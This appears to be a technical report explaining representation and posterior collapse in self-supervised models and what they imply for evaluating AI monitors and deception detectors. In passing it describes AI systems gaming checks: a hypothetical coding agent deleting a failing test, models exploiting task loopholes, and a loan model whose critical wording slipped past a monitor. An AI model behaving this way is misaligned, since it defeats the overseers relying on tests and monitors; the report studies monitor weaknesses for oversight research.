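# Representation Collapse and Degenerate Optima in Self-Supervised Learning as Warnings for AI Oversight Tools

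## How a model can meet its training objective and still tell us nothing

Representation collapse is a failure in which a model trained without labels gives different inputs the same or nearly the same internal code, and so loses the information that distinguishes them. The term comes mostly from work on images, but the problem is more general. Training lowers a single number, and a model can sometimes make that number very low without learning anything its builders wanted. This is relevant to AI safety because researchers now use similar training to build tools that examine AI systems' internals and report on them. A tool that has collapsed, or that carries information about the wrong thing, may still have a good training score.

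### The parts

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from its target. As the network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in that input (in a language model, a position is roughly a word). Activations contain the model's intermediate work, so people who want to supervise AI systems try to read them.

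In supervised learning, the target is a label that a person supplied, such as "heron" for a photo of a heron, while self-supervised learning takes its target from the data itself. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard examples. One can hide a word and train the network to predict it from the surrounding words, or recolour and crop a photo in two different ways and train the network to produce similar codes for both versions.

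Another common design is the autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the input into a code, whose components are called latents, and a decoder turns the code back into the input. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, copying would be trivial if the code were as large as the input, so designers make the code smaller or, in a sparse autoencoder, let only a few of its many latents be active at once.

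In this report, an oversight tool is any learned model that reports on what an AI system is doing or representing. It may be a second language model that reads transcripts and flags misbehaviour, or a network that turns activations into English sentences, such as a natural language autoencoder.

### Information, and information about what

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about something before looking. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only 0.081 bits, since one can nearly always guess the result. Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty once one has seen something else:

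I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

Let X be what one wants to know and Z the tool's output. Their mutual information is H(X) − H(X | Z), the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains on average once Z is known. If Z is the same whatever X is, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) proposed judging learned codes by their mutual information with the input, arguing that the usual training scores do not measure the quality of the code at all. They added that higher mutual information is not always better. A code that copies the input has the maximum possible but has arguably achieved nothing.

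The formula's result depends on what we choose as X. Alemi and colleagues took X to be the data, which is natural for a model of images. For an oversight tool, X could also be the text that the monitored system read, the system's internal state, or whether some claim about the system is true, and the result can differ a lot between these choices. Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a failing test and decides to delete the test instead. A tool that prints the request back shares a great deal of information with the input text. It also shares some with the agent's internal state, because that state depends on the request. But it adds nothing about the plan to delete the test beyond what a person could have guessed from reading the request. Truth is a separate question. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can pick out an internal state precisely and still be false about what that state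 does.

### The monitor that always answers "safe"

If a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts of an AI system at work, 100 of which contain something harmful, it can reach 99 percent accuracy by answering "safe" every time. With 1 percent of the transcripts harmful, the uncertainty about whether a given one is harmful is 0.081 bits, or about 808 bits for all 10,000. The monitor's answers remove none of this uncertainty because they are the same for every transcript.

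Statisticians know this problem well, but people still run into it. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) mentions several published methods whose accuracy was lower than a classifier would get by always predicting the more common class.

Asking a monitor for probabilities does not help by itself. Forecasts are calibrated when they add up to the number of events that actually occur, so if 100 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful, a monitor can be calibrated by giving every transcript a 1 percent chance of harm. Höltgen (2026) makes the same point about rain in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. A forecaster who always quotes the base rate also passes the stricter test that checks each forecast value separately, because there is only one value to check. Forecasting research therefore has a second concept, refinement,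 for how much information the forecasts contain. The idea goes back to the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg in the early 1980s. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) retells their example of two calibrated forecasters, one of whom is useless because he always gives a 0.5 chance of rain.

Two error rates immediately reveal the empty monitor. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models that act as monitors, uses the miss rate (the share of harmful cases that the monitor passes as safe) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags). Four imaginary monitors compare as follows on the same 10,000 transcripts.

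| Monitor | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Bits per transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "safe" | 99% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Catches 90 of the 100 harmful, wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless | 95% | 10% | 5% | 0.033 |
| Wrong every time | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.081 |
| Right every time | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.081 |

The monitor with 95 percent accuracy is less accurate than the empty one but far more useful. If a monitor's answers are independent of the truth, its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to 100 percent, whether it flags transcripts at random or never flags any.

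A yes-or-no monitor that is always wrong still carries all the information needed for a perfect monitor, because anyone who noticed could reverse its answers. Giving false answers is therefore a different fault from carrying no information. Reinterpreting the output may fix an informative tool that gives false answers, but it can't recover information that never reached the output.

### How empty solutions survive training

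A degenerate optimum is a solution that scores well on the training objective but lacks the information its users built it to supply. Its score may be the best possible or only the best among nearby solutions. A solution that lacks this information can be an optimum in three ways.

A model that tells us nothing may still have the best possible score on its training objective. If a network is trained only to give two crops of the same photo the same code, it can reach a loss of zero by outputting the number 7 for every photo. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) contains a short proof for a more realistic objective with two terms. One term pulls together the codes of two views, and the other trains a predictor to fill in missing parts of a code. A constant output brings both terms to zero, and neither can be negative, so no solution scores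 better, however the terms are weighted.

An empty solution can also trap training, even if it scores worse than a useful solution, when no downhill path leads out of it. Imagine a signal of strength 1 that passes through three amplifiers in a row, with gains a, b and c. The output should match the input, and large gains carry a small penalty, so the loss is (1 − abc)² + 0.1(a² + b² + c²). With all three gains at 1, the loss is 0.3. With all three at 0, no signal gets through and the loss is 1. Raising the gains from 0 to 0.1 increases the loss to 1.001, because the output barely changes while all three gains are small, but the penalty grows immediately. Training that moves downhill in small steps from a point close to zero will therefore end at zero.

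Collapse can also come late in training. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve by hand. The model keeps its classes apart when the data are perfectly classifiable. If there is a small fraction of examples that it cannot classify consistently, performance improves at first, but a slower process then draws the classes' representations together. A check made during the early improvement would miss this. How quickly it happens in large networks is a separate question, but the result is a reason to distrust a single early check.

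The remaining possibility is that an informative code and an empty one have the same loss. Suppose each data point is one flip of a fair coin, and the loss is the number of bits in the code plus the number of bits the decoder still needs to recover the flip. If the encoder copies the flip into the code, the code uses one bit and the decoder needs no more. If the code is empty, the decoder needs one bit. The loss is one bit in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor the code that contains the flip.

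Alemi and colleagues showed that the standard objective of the variational autoencoder, a widely used kind of autoencoder with a random code, can score an informative code and an empty one equally well when the networks are flexible enough. They also built a small example in which a hidden two-valued variable generated noisy data, and each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the variable (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Under the standard objective, the model reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its code carried at most 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model with an explicit target of 0.5 nats for the code, it reached 0.4999, matched the data equally well, and recovered the two hidden groups. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same results. Although the two kinds of code can tie in score, training does not seem equally likely to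 produce either in practice, since the standard objective repeatedly led to the empty code here.

The right repair depends on which of these problems a run has. A better starting point or a gentler training schedule may get it past a trap. If the empty solution has the best score, neither will help, and the objective itself has to change. If solutions tie, an outside preference has to break the tie, as the target of 0.5 nats did.

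### Why labels rescue an image model sooner than a monitor

*LeJEPA* (2025) notes that labels alone prevent complete collapse in supervised learning, since a code that is the same for every image cannot separate herons from lorries. Self-supervised image models train without labels, so they lack this protection until they are evaluated. The usual test freezes the network, fits one linear layer on top of its codes, and measures how well that layer predicts human labels. Balestriero and colleagues list accuracies between 68 and 72 percent for several well-tuned methods on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object. With a constant code, the layer must make the same guess for every image, which gives 0.1 percent accuracy if the kinds are equally common, so this test would soon reveal a complete collapse.

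Some checks don't need labels, but they are weaker. One estimates how many independent directions the codes fill. A collapsed code fills few, but a high count doesn't show that the codes are useful, because, as Balestriero and colleagues warn, a table of random numbers fills every direction.

Oversight tools often lack a labelled test, or have one that covers only the easy part of the problem. Yang and colleagues call the lack of reliably labelled misbehaviour the key challenge in evaluating monitors. They assembled 1,505 cases of misbehaviour and paired each with a harmless counterpart, so a monitor that labelled everything safe would score 50 percent while missing all the misbehaviour. For the hardest category, in which a model exploits loopholes in its task, they kept a case only if two experts agreed on the label. They also trained a small monitor on 153,581 examples of known, easily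 produced misbehaviour. It improved mainly on similar misbehaviour and did not improve reliably on new kinds, which suggests that good results on the cases we can label are limited evidence of how a monitor will perform on the rest.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, because the label depends on what a model believes and wants. They discuss a model that learned to judge loan applications from biased data, under a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, which got past the monitor. This language could be part of a plan to conceal something or a reflex left over from training, so it is unclear whether a working deception detector should flag it.

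One partial substitute is to train a hidden goal into a model and see whether a tool finds it. Smith and colleagues consider such workarounds valuable but not sufficient on their own, and Šekrst and Geld object that a model in ordinary use has no planted answer to check against.

Even a monitor that always answers "safe" is hard to recognize as broken from its answers alone, because harm is rare. If one transcript in 100 is harmful, a perfect monitor will answer "safe" 100 times in a row about 37 percent of the time. The one-in-100 rate was only an assumption for the example. Nobody knows the true rate of strategic deception by a deployed model, and it may be zero. In that case, a monitor that always answers "safe" would be correct every time, even though it would give the same answer if the model were deceptive.

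## Posterior collapse: when the decoder ignores the latent code

Alemi and colleagues' variational autoencoder reproduced its data almost perfectly with a latent code that carried almost no information. Researchers call this state posterior collapse and have argued about its causes for about a decade. In simple cases, they can calculate exactly how much information each latent will carry and check some of the explanations against those numbers.

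### The variational autoencoder and its objective

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a probability distribution over codes for each input x, usually a bell curve for each latent with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. During training, the model draws a random code z from this distribution, and the decoder assigns probabilities to the possible inputs given z. The designers fix a prior, p(z), which is the distribution of codes before the input is known, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The posterior is the distribution of codes once the input is known. If the posterior equals the prior for every input, the code carries no information about the input.

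Training maximizes a score called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution. The reconstruction term, on the left, is high when the decoder gives the actual input a high probability. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only if they are the same. For a single bell-curve latent it equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) nats, which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 0.82 when μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Any departure from the prior increases the KL divergence from zero, so it improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than that increase.

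The same score can be written another way:

ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

Here, log p(x) is the log-probability that the whole model gives to the input, averaging over all possible codes. The true posterior, p(z | x), is the distribution over codes that follows from the decoder and the prior by Bayes' rule. The encoder approximates this posterior, and this KL divergence measures the error. Because the divergence can't be negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(x).

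A strong decoder can make the code unnecessary, as a two-pixel example shows. Suppose the pixels in each image are both black or both white with equal probability, and the code is a single binary latent. If the decoder predicts each pixel separately, an empty code gives a loss of 2 bits per image. A code that holds the colour reduces the loss to 1 bit, which is for the code itself, since the decoder can then predict both pixels exactly. But if the decoder uses the first pixel to predict the second, an empty code also gives a loss of 1 bit, because the second pixel always matches the first. The two solutions then have equal loss, like the codes for the coin flip in the previous section.

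Small errors in the encoder break this tie. Suppose the encoder gets the colour right 90 percent of the time, while the decoder's probabilities are suited to a code that is right 99 percent of the time. The total number of bits needed with the code rises to 1.21, and the extra 0.21 bits are the error term in the version of the ELBO with log p(x). An empty code adds no such error, because the encoder is exactly right when it outputs the prior. Once a decoder can model the data alone, using the code cannot raise log p(x) and may well add an error. This would help explain why Alemi and colleagues kept getting the empty code when an informative one was available.

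Text models usually have this kind of decoder. In Bowman and colleagues' *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), the decoder predicted each word from both the code and the correct previous words. Chen, Kingma and colleagues described the resulting bias soon afterwards. Wang, Blei and Cunningham summarise that account in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023): an inexact encoder makes sending information through the code inefficient, so training may favour a solution that avoids the code.

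*Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* (Melis, György and Blunsom, 2020) proves that a model with an empty code can fit the data perfectly only if the decoder's independence assumptions are true of the data. A decoder that treats pixels as independent given the code would model almost any real image incorrectly if the code were empty. But an empty code can be optimal for a decoder that predicts each word from all the previous ones, because that decoder assumes no independence.

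### A case that can be solved by hand

Collapse can also occur without a strong decoder. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied a VAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear. Its best solution matches that of probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

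Along one such direction, the data have variance v. The decoder multiplies the latent by a weight w and assumes added noise of variance s, so the model predicts a variance of w² + s. If v is 4 and s is 1, the best choice is w² = 3. If v is 0.5 and s is still 1, the model predicts too much variance even when w is zero, and any use of the latent increases the excess, so the best weight is zero.

When the latent is in use, the variance of the encoder's distribution settles at s/v, and the distribution's mean has variance 1 − s/v across the data. With these values, most terms in the KL formula cancel, and the latent carries ½ ln(v/s) nats on average. If v is no larger than s, the latent carries no information.

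| Variance of the data in this direction | Information with noise variance 1 | Information with noise variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 nats | 0.35 nats |
| 1.5 | 0.20 nats | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With a noise variance of 2, only one latent still carries information, even though the data have not changed and the decoder is as weak as possible. The choice of units also matters. Halving every measurement reduces the variances to 1, 0.375 and 0.125, and with a noise variance of 1 all three latents are then empty. Lucas and colleagues point out that many public implementations fix the noise variance at 1.

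When the noise variance is fixed at 2, the best solution leaves two latents empty, so the model needs to be able to change the noise to avoid this. If a model with two latents also learns the noise variance, that variance falls to 0.5, the variance of the direction the latents don't capture, and the latents carry 1.04 and 0.55 nats. Lucas and colleagues show that training normally no longer gets stuck in the linear model's collapsed solutions when the model learns the noise.

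Deep networks follow this pattern only roughly. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With the noise variance fixed at 10, about 90 percent of the latents collapsed, compared with 27 percent at 1 and none at 0.01. The starting value still mattered when the networks learned the noise variance, with 74 percent collapsing from a start of 10 and 23 percent from a start of 0.01. The linear theory doesn't predict this effect, which suggests that training can get stuck in deep networks in ways that it doesn't in the linear model. Yet the run with the best ELBO started at 1 and ended with 48 percent of its latents collapsed, so the number of collapsed latents is a poor guide to how well a model fits its data.

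### Does collapse happen suddenly?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, compare collapse to a phase transition, like water freezing. For deep networks with Gaussian noise, they derive that the whole latent code collapses when the decoder's noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. In their tests on artificial data and two sets of small images, collapse occurred close to the predicted values.

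Their abstract also reports a discontinuity in the KL divergence at the threshold. The linear formula gives no such jump, since ½ ln(v/s) falls smoothly to zero as s approaches v. Only its slope jumps, from −1/(2v) to 0. Li and colleagues' results agree with the formula on this point. The curve they fitted to the KL divergence on the artificial data is 4.22s² − 8.54s + 4.32 below the threshold of s = 1, and it equals zero at s = 1. Their derivatives do jump, so the analogy with a phase transition still holds, but the information declines to zero gradually.

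The linear formula matches the fitted curve more closely than one might expect, given that the networks were nonlinear. The artificial data had variances of 1, 0.905, 0.819 and 0.741 in the four directions that the four latents could capture. With s = 0.5, the formula predicts a total of 1.09 nats, and the fitted curve gives 1.11. With s = 0.8, the formula predicts 0.18 nats, and the curve gives 0.19.

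Li and colleagues' threshold is the point where the last latent becomes empty. In the linear example, the noise of 2 is well below the largest variance of 4, yet two of the three latents are already empty. Their experiments show signs of the same one-by-one loss. Their proof covers only whether the empty solution is stable against small changes, and it treats the data as bell-shaped. With other data, a better solution that uses the code could exist even when the empty solution is stable.

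### Measuring collapse

The simplest measurement is the KL divergence of each latent from the prior. Lucas and colleagues call a latent collapsed if this is below a small threshold, such as 0.01 nats, for at least 99 percent of inputs. A KL of zero means that the latent is empty, but a high KL doesn't mean that it is informative. If an encoder outputs μ = 3 and σ = 1 for every input, it pays 4.5 nats each time for a code that never changes. The average KL has two parts:

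average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The mutual information I(x; z) is the useful part of the KL. The rest of the KL measures how far the distribution of codes across the whole dataset is from the prior. In the example with μ = 3, all 4.5 nats are in this second part. In *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) saw something similar in one training run on Yelp reviews. The KL rose early while the mutual information stayed small, and the code later collapsed completely.

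Another common measure counts active units, which are latents whose mean has a variance above 0.01 across inputs. It correctly gives zero for the encoder that always outputs μ = 3. But the threshold is low enough that many active latents can carry little information. A latent whose mean has a variance of 0.01, with σ close to 1, carries about 0.005 nats, so 30 latents just above the threshold could carry about 0.15 nats in total.

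Estimating the mutual information directly is better in principle but harder to do well. He and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is biased. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, it gave between 3.84 and 3.93 nats for four models whose KL ranged from 10 to 70, which looks more like an upper limit of the estimator than a property of the models. Melis and colleagues note that the encoder's KL can also badly overestimate or underestimate how much the model uses its latents, particularly when training draws several codes for each input.

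These measures all apply to the encoder, but it is also useful to test whether the decoder responds to the code. In *λ-VAE*, Demisse (2026) measured how much the decoder's output probabilities change when a latent changes slightly. Two image models that predicted pixels in sequence had almost the same loss, 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but differed by a factor of 6.2 on this measure. A cruder check is to give the decoder the code of a different input and see whether its predictions get worse.

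### Why training ends with an empty code

Lucas and colleagues proved that in a linear VAE, the ELBO has no local maxima that log p(x) lacks, so training on the exact likelihood would not remove any of them. The KL term in the objective therefore can't be the whole explanation for posterior collapse, though many researchers blamed it because an empty code brings it to zero.

Junxian He and colleagues attribute the collapse to the order in which the encoder and decoder learn. They trained a small VAE on artificial sequences of ten symbols and tracked the codes of 500 of them. At first neither network linked the code to the input. The decoder then began to respond to the code, so the true posterior differed between inputs, but the encoder still gave nearly every input the same distribution. The mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior is the error term in the ELBO.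 Training can reduce it by improving the encoder or by making the decoder stop responding to the code, and in ordinary training the decoder stopped responding.

He and colleagues therefore updated the encoder repeatedly before each decoder update, typically 30 to 100 times, until its score stopped improving. They returned to ordinary training once the mutual information on held-out data stopped rising, usually within five passes through the data. The table gives their results for models with 32 latents on two text datasets. "Loss" is the estimated negative log-likelihood per text, so lower is better. The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by 0.2 throughout training, while annealing gradually raises that term's weight to 1.

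| Training | Yahoo: loss | KL | Mutual information | Active units | Yelp: loss | KL | Mutual information | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 329.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VAE with annealing | 328.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| β-VAE, weight 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 3.3 | 20.4 | 360.7 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 356.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
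| Extra updates with annealing | 326.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 15.0 | 355.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 11.3 |
| Language model without a code | 328.0 | – | – | – | 358.1 | – | – | – |

Ordinary training collapsed in these runs even though a better solution existed, but that solution improved the loss only slightly. On Yahoo, going from an empty code to one with 3 nats of information improved the loss by 0.8 out of 329, and the result was no better than a language model with no latent code. The extra updates also made training two to four times slower.

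Wang and colleagues attribute posterior collapse to the model and the data. They call a latent non-identifiable if the probability of the data is the same whatever value the latent takes, and they prove that the true posterior collapses to the prior exactly when this holds. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(z) × p(x | z), so it equals the prior p(z) exactly when p(x | z) doesn't depend on z.

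They illustrate this with 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters and a flexible model with a latent variable for cluster membership. One solution assigns each cluster its own label. In another, both labels stand for the same mixture of the two clusters. Both solutions give the data the same likelihood, but in the second the label is useless. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) treats posterior collapse as a form of a long-known problem in factor analysis, where the data don't determine the values of the hidden factors.

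The theorem is correct, but it describes the collapsed state more than it explains how a model gets there. Wang and colleagues conclude that collapse comes mainly from the model and data rather than from optimization. The results of He and colleagues fit poorly with that conclusion, because they kept the model and data the same and changed only the schedule of updates. The new schedule steered training towards weights at which the latent is identifiable, which is consistent with the theorem but means that the schedule affected whether the model collapsed. The theorem also covers only the true posterior, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder's approximation can collapse by itself.

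A slow encoder can't be the only cause either, because in the linear example with noise 2, even a perfect encoder leaves two latents empty. It seems more reasonable to treat these accounts as answers to different questions. Identifiability describes the collapsed state, the likelihood determines whether that state is a maximum, and the speed of the encoder affects whether training reaches it. Melis and colleagues combine the accounts in a similar way. They list noisy gradients, a poor approximation to the posterior, and objectives that don't distinguish informative codes from empty ones as causes. They also note that collapse removes both the noise from sampling codes and the approximation error.

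Demisse explains why a nearly empty latent tends to stay that way. The KL term pushes σ towards 1 with a force of 1/σ − σ, while the reconstruction term usually pushes it down. Suppose the reconstruction force is 8(1 − σ)². At σ = 0.5, the reconstruction force is 2 and the KL force is 1.5, so the latent stays in use. At σ = 0.9, they are 0.08 and 0.21, so σ continues towards 1. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), which uses a VAE-like objective to solve visual puzzles, reports that, in practice, important parts of the code never recovered once their KL reached zero.

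*Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) disputes an earlier claim by Wang and Ziyin that letting the encoder learn its variance is not a cause of collapse. If the variance is fixed and equal for all latents, rotating the code doesn't change the score, so one informative direction can be spread over two latents and neither looks empty. With learned variances, the best solution puts each informative direction in its own latent and leaves the surplus latents exactly empty. Rotation doesn't change the total information, so two equally informative codes can have different numbers of collapsed latents.

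### Remedies, and what a higher KL is worth

KL annealing, which Bowman and colleagues introduced, starts with zero weight on the KL term and gradually raises it to its full value. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) reports that the KL usually rises sharply while the weight is low, drops as the weight increases, and then recovers a little. Without other measures, it normally still ends at zero. Lucas and colleagues also found that collapse typically returned once ordinary training resumed. Annealing ends with the original objective, so it can at most get training past a trap, though it helped when He and colleagues combined it with extra encoder updates.

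A constant lower weight on the KL term has a different effect. Li and colleagues show that multiplying the term by β moves the collapse threshold just as multiplying the noise variance by β would. In the linear example with noise variance 2, halving the weight therefore makes the latent code carry as much information as it would with variance 1, and the model uses the second latent again. However, the model no longer maximizes a bound on the likelihood under the original noise variance, and it may fit the data less well, as the β-VAE did on Yahoo and Yelp.

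Free bits, a method from Kingma and colleagues, makes the first part of each latent's KL free. The penalty becomes

Σ max(KL of the latent, λ)

If λ is 0.5 nats, a latent with a KL of 0.2 incurs the same penalty as an empty one, so the penalty neither pushes the latent to become empty nor encourages the encoder to use it. A latent with μ = 1 and σ = 1 for every input has a KL of exactly 0.5 and carries no information. Only the reconstruction term can encourage the encoder to put information in the latent, and its effect is weak if the decoder can get that information elsewhere. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) rejects free bits for its own model because of the model's structure, noting that the method suits a standard VAE because the code is the decoder's only source of information there. The same difficulty arises with a code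 written in ordinary language if its reader can partly do without it.

One can also weaken the decoder. Bowman and colleagues randomly replaced some of the previous words with a marker for an unknown word, so that the code would be more useful to the decoder. In the two-pixel example, hiding the first pixel half the time raises the average loss with an empty code to 1.5 bits, while the loss with a code that holds the colour stays at 1 bit. This changes which solution is best, but only by withholding information that a good model of text would use.

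Wang and colleagues instead built a decoder in which different codes always give different distributions over the data. This rules out exact collapse but slows training, and it still allows near-collapse. In the linear model, any nonzero weight meets the requirement, but with w = 0.001 and noise 1 the latent carries about 0.0000005 nats. In practice, though, their models kept more information than the alternatives they tested. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, object that such methods restrict the network's design, and propose an additional loss term instead.

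Raising the KL doesn't by itself make a code meaningful. In He et al.'s experiments on Yahoo, a β-VAE had a KL of 19.1 nats but an estimated mutual information of only 3.3, and it fitted the data worse than the collapsed model. Wang et al. tested the same method on a subset of the Yelp data and got a KL of 10.0 and an estimated mutual information of 0.1. Demisse's method, which reduces the random noise in the code, raised the number of active latents on a version of MNIST from 14 to 29 out of 30 and improved the loss. But on Omniglot, the setting with the best loss produced worse new images than a milder one, because the codes had drifted from the prior.

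The 3 nats in He and colleagues' Yahoo code are enough to sort texts into about 20 equally common groups. The texts could be grouped by topic, length or opening words, and the code would still hold 3 nats. Melis and colleagues therefore treat mutual information as a stand-in for performance on the tasks people care about. Wang and colleagues checked what their latents contained by comparing them with human labels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They found that their latents predicted the type of clothing much better than an ordinary VAE's did.

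## Complete and dimensional collapse in learned embeddings

A variational autoencoder has to reconstruct its input, so an empty code usually increases its reconstruction error. Joint-embedding methods, which produce many current image models, don't reconstruct the input. Their basic loss measures only the distance between the codes of two altered versions of an image, and, as the first section showed, a constant code reduces it to zero. Researchers have found several ways to prevent this complete collapse, but the codes can still lose some information, which is harder to notice.

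### Why matching views is not enough

Researchers call the two altered versions of an image "views." An encoder turns each view into a vector called the representation. A small second network, the projector, usually turns the representation into another vector, the embedding, and the loss compares the two views' embeddings. After training, users discard the projector and keep the encoder.

Suppose the loss is just the squared distance between the two embeddings, ‖z − z′‖². Halving every embedding divides the loss by four, whatever the embeddings encode, so training can easily shrink them all toward a constant. Complete collapse occurs when every input gets the same embedding.

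### What the main methods add

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR add negative pairs, which are views of different images, and push their embeddings apart. Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, give the usual loss, InfoNCE, as

loss = −log [ exp(s(z, z′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(z, zⱼ)) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings divided by a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over the matching view and all the negatives. With one match and three negatives, a constant embedding gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.39. If the embeddings of the four images instead point up, right, down and left in a plane, and the temperature is 0.1, the loss is about 0.0001. Negative pairs therefore penalize complete collapse. But the four embeddings achieve this low loss using only two dimensions, even if the network has 128 available.

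BYOL (Grill et al., 2020) and SimSiam (Chen and He, 2020) need no negatives. A predictor network takes the embedding of one view and predicts the embedding of the other, which training treats as a fixed target by applying a stop-gradient. In BYOL, a slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the target.

A constant embedding would still give these methods a loss of zero, so it isn't obvious why they work. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, credit Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) with an explanation based on how the predictor and the embeddings develop together. The directions the predictor stretches come to line up with those in which the embeddings vary.

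Once they line up, a single direction can illustrate the mechanism. Let an image be a number with variance 1, and let each view add separate noise with variance 0.25. The encoder multiplies a view by w, the predictor multiplies the result by p, and weight decay pulls both weights towards zero at a rate of 0.15. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the weights change as follows:

dw/dt = wp(1 − 1.25p) − 0.15w

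dp/dt = w²(1 − 1.25p) − 0.15p

If w and p start at the same value, they stay equal. They settle at 0.6 from any start above 0.2 and shrink to zero from any start below it. The loss at 0.6 is 0.09, compared with zero for the collapsed solution, but training stays there. Without the predictor (p fixed at 1) or without the stop-gradient, w always shrinks. The protection thus comes from the path that training takes, even though the collapsed solution has a lower loss. *LeJEPA* reports that image models of this kind fall to chance-level accuracy when both the predictor and the slowly updated teacher are removed and nothing replaces them.

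A third family of methods changes the objective. VICReg, from Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, penalises embedding components whose standard deviation across a batch of images is too small, and also penalises covariance between different components. Barlow Twins, from Zbontar and colleagues, pushes the correlation between matching components of the two views' embeddings towards 1 and all other correlations towards 0. Both rule out constant embeddings and embeddings that repeat one number in every component.

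Uncorrelated components can still be redundant. If the first component u follows a standard normal distribution and the second is (u² − 1)/√2, both have variance 1 and their correlation is zero, yet the first completely determines the second. *LeJEPA* argues more generally that a penalty on finitely many moments, such as means and variances, allows shortcuts because it doesn't fix the whole distribution.

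### Dimensional collapse

Jing and colleagues tested whether negative pairs make a network use all its embedding dimensions. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and collected the 128-component embeddings of the validation images. They computed the singular values of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which are the variances along 128 perpendicular directions. A number of these were essentially zero, so the embeddings occupied only a subspace of the 128-dimensional space, which is dimensional collapse.

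They derived two mechanisms, both in linear networks. The first is strong alteration of the images. In a one-layer network, the weight matrix W follows

W(t) = W(0) exp(Xt)

where X is the covariance of the data minus the covariance that the alterations add, each with weights that depend on how similar the embeddings are. If the data have variance 1 in some direction and the alterations add 0.5, the weight in that direction grows. If the alterations add 1.5, it shrinks, and by time 10 it is below 1 percent of its starting value. The derivation holds X fixed, although X changes during real training. Jing and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 16 dimensions, where strong noise in a block of eight made weights vanish.

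Losing a direction in this way is partly intended. Heavily recolouring the training images trains an encoder to ignore colour, which may help it recognise cars but make it worse at finding ripe fruit. Whether the missing direction matters depends on the later task, which the training objective doesn't include.

The second mechanism operates even when the alterations are mild, provided the network has more than one layer. If two layers have the same gain g along some direction, that gain grows at a rate proportional to g³, so directions that start small hardly grow. For example, suppose two directions have gains of 0.5 and 0.1 per layer, and the constant of proportionality is 1. The combined gains of the two layers start at 0.25 and 0.01, a ratio of 25. At time 1.9 they are 5 and 0.0104, a ratio of about 480. In a single layer, both would have grown by the same factor. Researchers call this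 tendency implicit regularisation because no term in the loss specifies it. Neither gain reaches zero, so the strict rank doesn't fall, but the weak direction contributes almost no variance.

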